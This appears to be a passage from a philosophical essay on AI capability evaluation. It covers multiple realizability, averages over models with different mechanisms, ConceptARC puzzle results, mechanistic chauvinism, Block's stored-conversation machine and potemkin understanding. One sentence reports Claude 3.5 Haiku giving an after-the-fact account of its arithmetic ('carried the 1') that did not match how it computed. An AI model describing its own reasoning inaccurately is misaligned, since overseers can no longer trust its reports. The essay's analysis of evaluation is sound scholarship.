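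Training a neural network resembles selection in that it favours correct answers however the network produces them. The network's design and the penalties used in training restrict the available solutions. The circles in modular-addition networks look like a design property, since Tan and colleagues derived their advantage from the penalty on large weights. Llama's "echo", which made it favour 114 as well as 14, looks more like the pilots' toothache, so there is no reason to expect it in the carry program.

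As Block acknowledges, the weakness of his reply is that it is easy to invent stories about what selection should favour. One could argue that it should favour distracting pain, because the sufferer will then attend to the cause, or pain that can be ignored, because someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle. Block also admits that nobody knows how tightly the laws of nature restrict the ways of building a mind, so nobody knows how far Kim is wrong. With neural networks, researchers can at least change the design or the penalty, train again and see whether the property remains.

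### An average that describes no model

A category with unlike realizers can still support a statistical generalisation. Sober gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that these cause cancer with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability of cancer among smokers is then a weighted average:

p = p₁ × (share of smokers who inhale A₁) + p₂ × (share who inhale A₂).

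The same formula applies to an invented population of models that all get perfect scores on sums written in digits. Suppose that 70% of the models use a mechanism that also gets 95% of sums written in words right. The other 30% use a mechanism that gets only 10% of those right. The average score on sums in words is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695, or 69.5%.

No model in the population scores near the average of 69.5%. Someone who chose a model at random and relied on the average would underestimate its score by 25.5 percentage points in 70% of cases and overestimate it by 59.5 points in the rest. A buyer who needed a model that scores at least 60% might be satisfied by the average, but would have a 30% chance of choosing one that scores 10%.

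Asking the chosen model a single sum in words greatly improves the prediction. If it answers correctly, the probability that it has the better mechanism rises from 70% to 0.665/0.695, or about 96%, and its expected score on further sums is about 91%. If it answers incorrectly, the probability falls to 0.035/0.305, or about 11%, and the expected score to about 20%. A particular model's own answers therefore predict its performance on sums in words much better than the label "can add", which is a poor predictor.

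The example also shows a limit to the argument from jade. The geologists were misled because all their samples happened to be jadeite. If a researcher draws ten models at random from the invented population, the chance that all ten have the better mechanism is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. Ten random models that all did well would therefore be fairly good evidence that most of the others would too, even if the researcher knew nothing about mechanisms. Ten models from one developer would be much weaker evidence, because they might all share the same mechanism.

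Random sampling supports conclusions only about the population sampled. If next year's models had the opposite mix, with 30% using the better mechanism, the average would fall to 35.5%, although neither mechanism had changed. Sober makes the related point in a footnote that if a law has to hold at all times, it is doubtful that a probability of this kind expresses a law when the property is multiply realizable.

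Sober's main targets were Putnam and Fodor, who thought higher-level explanations were better because they were more general. Putnam's example was a cubic peg, slightly under an inch wide, that fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole of the same width. He thought the shapes explained this and the particles did not. Sober answers that both explain it, and that choosing between breadth and detail is a matter of taste. That is reasonable when both explanations are true and someone only wants to understand what happened, but the choice matters more when someone wants to intervene. Sober points out that tumours caused by different carcinogens might respond to different treatments. Similarly, a fix that improves one mechanism for addition might do nothing for another.

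### A stricter definition of capability

The invented population consists of models with the same score, but a score may be too weak a basis for calling something a capability. Philosophers have proposed a stricter definition, the conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA). It defines a capability as follows:

A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across test questions, it reliably succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

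The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each token. In this account, "trying" to do X is shorthand for producing an output directed at X, and doesn't assume that models have intentions. An output passes a simple behavioural test for trying if it changes when a relevant part of the input changes, and stays the same when only an irrelevant part does.

For instance, a user could tell a model to answer 57 to every question and then ask for 23 + 34. The answer would be right, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but its answer could change if the user wrote "plus" instead of "+". Neither model gets 57 by adding, so neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

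Evaluators who follow the account discard the outputs that fail this test and calculate the success rate for the rest. Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums, refuses to answer 300 of them and gets 665 of the other 700 right. Its raw score is 66.5%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Frequent refusals can therefore produce a middling score, as can averaging over two different mechanisms. The success rate becomes less informative as evaluators discard more outputs, because a model that attempts only a narrow range of sums may fail on the others.

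The definition excludes a model that has memorised the answers to a published test, because the model will fail on new questions of the same kind and so lacks the general capability. But the definition allows some lookup tables. The account's own example is a man who judges whether Ming vases are genuine. If he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a table with all 3,481 answers to addition modulo 59 would count as able to do that task. Capabilities in this sense can still be multiply realizable.

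A capability defined this way is more projectible than a score, because the model must still succeed when the wording or the numbers change. But evaluators choose the range of questions beforehand, preferably to match the model's intended use, and they consider only changes within that range. All the models in the invented population may have the capability "adds numbers written in digits". If the evaluators include sums written in words and require high accuracy, the 30% with the weaker mechanism no longer qualify, and the label becomes a good guide to performance on both formats.

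*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues) proposes building and maintaining machine-learning systems around narrow specifications of behaviour, called capabilities. With a narrow label such as "adds two-digit numbers written in Spanish words", two mechanisms are less likely to differ unnoticed, but each label needs its own test. Evaluators therefore often use a broad benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, to judge abilities that nobody has tested separately. They then assume that success on one set of questions projects to another, which is the kind of inference that the argument from jade calls into question.

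### Shapiro's dilemma

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a difficulty for anyone who wants both unlike realizers and informative laws. If two realizers do not differ in any way that matters to how they do their job, they are really one realizer, and whatever they have in common explains the regularities that hold for both. If they do differ in ways that matter, they may share nothing except that they do the job. The only generalisations about both would then follow from the description of the job, so nobody would need an experiment to discover them.

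Rosenberg (2001), in *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences*, calls Shapiro's dilemma unreal because Shapiro overlooked natural selection, the most important natural source of multiple realization. Selection keeps whatever works, regardless of its structure, so it should produce many realizers that differ in ways that matter. Rosenberg adds that Shapiro's solution leads back to the conclusion that many special sciences are not empirical sciences at all. The comparison with selection makes it more plausible that training also produces different mechanisms, but it does not by itself explain why those mechanisms would share any interesting laws. That explanation also requires something like Block's limits on design.

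To decide which differences matter, Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out four conditions in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In simplified form, two systems are different realizers of a kind only if:

1. One way of classifying things, such as by capability, puts them in the same kind.
2. Another, such as by mechanism, puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
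4. The difference is more than the ordinary variation found within the shared kind.

The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) illustrates the general idea with timepieces. An hourglass is not a realization of a watch, because it is too unlike one. Two analogue watches that differ only in the length of their minute hands are not different realizations, because that difference is not relevant enough.

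These conditions rule out many apparent cases of multiple realization in AI. Two copies of the carry program on chips of different colours fail the third condition, because colour plays no part in how either copy adds. A transformer with a rotated residual stream fails the second if researchers classify networks by their computational steps. The lookup table and the carry program meet all four conditions. They differ in how they get from two numbers to a total, which is what makes both count as adders. Whether disc and torus networks meet the conditions depends on how finely the second classification describes a mechanism, so the conditions do not remove the grain problem.

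### What follows from the task and what depends on the mechanism

The lookup table and the carry program share some properties simply because they get the sums right. On numbers up to 99, both must give the same answer to 47 + 38 as to 38 + 47, and both must be able to produce 199 different answers, from 0 to 198. Both must use the last digit of each number, because changing that digit changes the total. These generalisations hold for every realizer, including those nobody has built yet. They can be useful, since someone who only wants correct totals on an invoice does not need to know how a model adds.

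Shapiro is right that such generalisations are not very informative. Yetman makes a similar point about explanation in general. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes, and saying that it represents the feeder's position explains all of them at once, whereas a neurobiological account would differ from route to route. But an account can be so unified that it explains nothing, as with "what happens, happens", which applies to everything.

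Some generalisations fall between these extremes because they follow from the task together with the limits on how a system can carry it out. For example, McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for modular addition grows only logarithmically. This result is far from obvious, and it covers networks that differ in other respects, though not a lookup table, which uses no circles. Such results are the best answer to Shapiro's dilemma because they are informative without requiring the realizers to be identical. How far each result extends depends on which mechanisms share the relevant limits.

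Other findings depend entirely on the mechanism. The following examples from addition differ in how far they can be projected:

| Finding about one model | What it depends on | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the two numbers does not affect the answer | Getting the sums right | Every model that gets them right |
| The number of circles grows slowly with the modulus | The task and the use of circles | Other networks that add with circles |
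| Removing circles causes errors on nearly opposite numbers | Averaging points on a circle | Other disc networks |
| Most sums written in English words fail | How well words activate the neurons used for digits | Models that process words in a similar way |

Testing the next model on sums in words is usually easier than working out its mechanism. Testing is harder when the new conditions are rare or dangerous, or do not exist yet. Researchers then have to predict from what they know about other models, and if a finding depends on the mechanism, they need evidence that the new model shares that mechanism.

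## Whether a method unlike the human one counts: abstract puzzles and mechanistic chauvinism

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside", "above" and "the same". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with people on these puzzles. OpenAI's model o3 scored slightly higher than people did, but for about 27% of its correct answers, the rule it gave was either wrong or not the one the puzzle's designers intended. The paper concluded that accuracy alone can overstate how well a model has grasped the intended concepts. A harsher critic might conclude that a model cannot reason abstractly at all if it solves the puzzles in a way no person would. Philosophers have argued about that kind of inference since the 1970s.

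### Right answers and the rules behind them

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects and leaving everything in between. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) arranged the puzzles in groups that each vary a single concept, so that researchers could check whether a solver had grasped it. The designers made the puzzles easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts, which put the human figure at 73%.

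The researchers tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 test grids, once as images and once as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. People saw only images. The models had to give a rule with each answer, which the researchers sorted by hand. An "intended" rule captures the designers' concept, an "unintended" rule fits all the example pairs in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

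These are the results for models that could also run Python code:

| | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images | Share of correct answers with an unintended rule | Share with an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

In the last two columns, the models' figures are for text and the human figures are for images. About 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Leaving those out raises the human total for the two columns from about 7% to about 9%, which is still well below the models' totals.

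In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. In another puzzle, about stacked shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of its outline. A partly covered shape often has cells missing, so the rule fitted the examples, but it could easily fail if a hollow shape lay on top.

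Calculations from the researchers' percentages show that o3's answer was right about 96% of the time when it gave the intended rule, compared with about 55% when it gave an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Part of the gap may arise because models fall back on odd rules when a puzzle is hard. Even so, many of the unintended rules fitted the examples but failed on the next grid, and those failures had already lowered the models' accuracy scores.

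People never saw the digits, so they could not have used them, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw them. This makes the comparison less fair than it looks. But the format is probably not the whole explanation. When o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, although it may have used Python to turn some of the images back into numbers.

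It is also uncertain how closely the stated rules reflect what the models did. In the text condition, the rule matched the answer grid in 92% to 98% of cases, and Beger and colleagues treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. But a model could still have produced a matching rule after the fact, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it carried the 1. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule also fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a model may reach its answer to the same puzzle in different ways on different runs.

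With image inputs, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 gave that rule for 40.0% of the grids but answered only 29.2% correctly, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

### Newer models and more puzzles

Beger and colleagues later ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest the model had overfitted to the usual digits. But it kept more than four-fifths of its score, so most of its success did not depend on them. Unfamiliar symbols may also make a grid harder to read, so keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would be a cleaner test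 of the numerical shortcuts.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle instead of three, and tests only models with public weights. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

Narrow rules would produce that pattern, but so would mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that always found the right rule and applied it correctly 90% of the time would get all ten grids right in only about 35% of the puzzles (0.9¹⁰). The 23% alone does not show that the model usually had the wrong rule.

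Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the model represents the puzzles internally. For each puzzle, they measured how often another puzzle with the same label was closer to it than one with a different label, where chance would give 50%. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the figure was 73.4% when the label was the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% when it was the designers' concept. The model seems to sort puzzles by what the solver has to do more than by ideas such as "inside". This is a general way to sort puzzles, though it differs from the designers'. The researchers have not yet changed these representations to test whether the model relies on them.

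### Chauvinism and liberalism

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist treats any substantial difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even if the model does as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. If a model has learned a general algorithm for adding that differs somewhat from the one people use, the difference alone is no reason to deny that the model can add. A model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it could not apply them to new cases. For Millière and Rathkopf, competence depends on how general and flexible a system's computations are. By that standard, a model that combines a rough estimate of a sum with its exact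 last digit is competent to the extent that the method works, even if schoolchildren add differently.

They define competence as the capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions. Failure on new cases therefore counts against competence only if nothing incidental caused it. Their example is a type of letter puzzle in which, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Language models matched average human performance on such puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which those models did badly without tools.

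Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle such cases by finding out where the failure comes from. It counts against the model's competence only if it comes from the same parts and operations that produce the model's successes. A network that has learned modular addition but still gives wrong answers because old memorised ones interfere would be competent on this view. Without this test, a defender could excuse any failure by blaming some obstacle. But applying it requires looking inside the model, which outsiders often cannot do.

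Beger and colleagues are not mechanistic chauvinists in this sense. They say that unintended rules are not incorrect, and that it can be desirable for AI to reason in non-human ways, as when it finds new patterns in protein data. But they deny that a high score shows *human-like* abstraction.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that a model must meet. If the definition of an ability included the biology behind it, no computer could have the ability and there would be nothing to investigate. Their position responds to the objection that human thought is the only proper yardstick because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from text written by people.

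The charge of chauvinism is much older than language models. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it grants them to things that do not. In Block's terms, Putnam was objecting that the brain-state theory of pain is chauvinist.

Block imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and then discover that their psychology works very differently from ours. The two psychologies differ as two engineering designs might, where one stores a lot and calculates little and the other does the reverse. Block argued that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that the Martians do not think or enjoy anything.

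Block's example of liberalism is a human body run by a crowd of tiny men. Each man watches for one signal, and when it comes he presses one button and changes a card on the wall. Together they reproduce the whole pattern of inputs, internal states and outputs that describes a person. Block doubted that this body would have a mind, though it would have one under any theory that defines the mind by that pattern. He argued that no version of the theory could avoid both liberalism and chauvinism.

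Similarly, a capability label based only on a test score is too liberal if it covers a model that has memorised the answers, and a label that requires the human method is chauvinist.

### A machine with stored conversations

Millière and Rathkopf's standard excludes a lookup table because it fails on new cases. Block later described a table that never meets a new case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he considered every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out all the strings in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them. The machine then works as follows:

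1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes all the intelligence on display to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

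Nobody could build the machine, because even if a judge had only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10⁶⁰ different sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence.

Block also gives an example that anyone could try, in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that Jones is good at chess. Block says we already accept that performance is misleading if it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

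Block's view is not a return to chauvinism, because he does not require intelligent behaviour to come from a human kind of process, or from any single kind. He only rules out some kinds, including the machine's but not the Martians'. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. Many mechanisms fall between a table of stored replies and a Martian's processing, such as a large set of narrow rules for arithmetic, and Block gives no way to decide which of them are rich enough.

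*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, rather than its inner workings. This reply is easiest to defend if the machine's limits show up in conversation. For example, the machine cannot discuss this morning's news unless its programmers foresaw it. But Block notes that an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either.

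Block grants that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly and denies only that this capacity is enough for intelligence. In terms of capability labels, the machine can hold an hour's conversation, and its mechanism doesn't change that. The mechanism disqualifies it from the label "intelligent", which means more than giving the right replies.

### Tests designed for people

A better reason to compare models with people is that an exam covers only part of a subject, and the examiner has to infer the rest. A teacher who reads a correct definition of a haiku usually concludes that the student understands haikus, without asking for a hundred of them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is reasonable only because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku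 have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a question or two will reveal it.

They put the argument formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of examples for which the following holds:

if a person's f agrees with f\* on everything in S, then f = f\*.

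A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary for a valid test. A test can be valid as long as each of the model's misunderstandings, however strange, leads to a wrong answer on at least one question. Models that work differently from humans can therefore still be tested, but test designers have to find out how the models go wrong and write questions that expose those errors. HANS, for example, contains questions written to expose suspected shortcuts in sentence inference.

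Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias to see how often they go wrong in this way. The models defined each concept and then had to use it by classifying examples, producing one that met given requirements, or editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

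The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the share of later questions that a model got wrong after giving a correct definition. It was 0.40 for both producing examples and editing. For classification it was 0.55, but the researchers doubled that figure so that 1 would mean guessing, and the models actually got about 27% of the answers wrong.

A definition may be too weak a test, since many students can recite one without being able to use it. The researchers therefore also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Under this stricter test, the credited models did only modestly better on further questions.

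In another experiment, models judged whether their own examples were genuine. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in less than 2%. Some models therefore seem to have no single interpretation of a concept, right or wrong, which fits poorly with treating a misunderstanding as one fixed function f. The researchers also had models write, answer and grade new questions related to MMLU benchmark questions they had already answered correctly. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes.

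A serious weakness of the study is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail at the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing, but a rate of 0.40 means little without a human rate for comparison. Their measure also counts every slip as a failure of understanding. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current models. The argument about tests does not depend on the rates.

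Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem with tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a classic test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass such tests, but when a researcher made the bag transparent, the model often failed to realise that the person would now see the popcorn. A child who passed the first version would be unlikely to make that mistake, so passing is weaker evidence of theory of mind in the model than in the child.

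Failing the test was also weaker evidence that a model didn't understand that people have beliefs. Another team found that many of the errors disappeared once the question spelled out what being transparent implies. Those models had apparently failed to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

### Three complaints about a mechanism

Critics of a model's method may mean that it is not human, that it is narrow, or that it is not what the test was supposed to measure. These complaints often occur together, as in Claude's rule about stacked shapes, but they can come apart:

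| Mechanism | The usual human method? | Works well beyond the test? | What the test was meant to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing only the weights on a balance beam | Yes, in some children | No | No |
| Estimating a sum's size and finding its last digit | Not the school method | As far as the estimate is good enough | Yes, if the test is only about correct totals |
| Finding the bottom shape by how much of its outline it fills | No | No | No |
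| Deciding what is outside a shape by looking for a path to the edge | Probably not | Yes, for closed shapes | No, according to the graders |

The last row is based on a rule that Gemini gave for a puzzle about "inside" and "outside". Beger and colleagues classed the rule as unintended because it tests whether neighbouring cells connect to the edge of the grid and does not mention containers. But this test is a sound way to tell inside from outside, since nothing inside a closed shape can reach the edge without crossing the shape. A programmer might well choose it. Gemini's full rule had a different flaw, which was that it changed only cells directly beside the empty space outside and so would have left the middle of a large object untouched. The category "unintended" therefore includes both rules that are merely unfamiliar and rules that will soon fail.

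If a model uses a nonhuman method, that alone is no evidence that it lacks the capability, but it is a reason to distrust tests that rely on human patterns of error and to write new ones. Using a nonhuman method matters directly only if the capability's label refers to people, as "human-like reasoning" does, or if people have to follow and predict what the model is doing. Beger and colleagues mention the second reason when they argue that AI needs to grasp human concepts to work well with us.

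A method's narrowness counts against the capability, but only relative to a stated range of problems. The children's rule on the balance beam is entirely human and still gets many problems wrong. A model with Claude's rule for the middle colour can solve that puzzle as written, but not the same puzzle with different digits, so the claim that it "can find the middle" is broader than the rule supports.

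A model that uses a mechanism the test's designers did not have in mind may still have a capability, though perhaps not the one the test names. o3 can solve most ConceptARC puzzles when they are presented as digits. Its score is weaker evidence that it has the concepts of "above" and "inside", because rules that don't use those concepts can also earn points. Block's machine is an extreme case. It can handle any topic within its hour of conversation, but it does so without thought, which the conversation test was supposed to detect.

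Mathematicians can ignore how a finished result was found, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof without that information. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, whether the prover had a deep idea, recombined old arguments or searched blindly for a week.

The method does affect what a prover is likely to prove next. Suppose two AI provers have each proved the same 50 theorems, one by adapting proofs from a library and the other by inventing new intermediate results when it gets stuck. Both will probably prove a 51st theorem if it resembles something in the library, but only the second has much chance if it doesn't. A mathematician who chooses the wrong prover loses only some computing time, because the checker will reject a bad proof. A doctor who relies on a model for diagnosis has no such checker, and may not discover that the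 model's method fails on unfamiliar cases until a patient is harmed.
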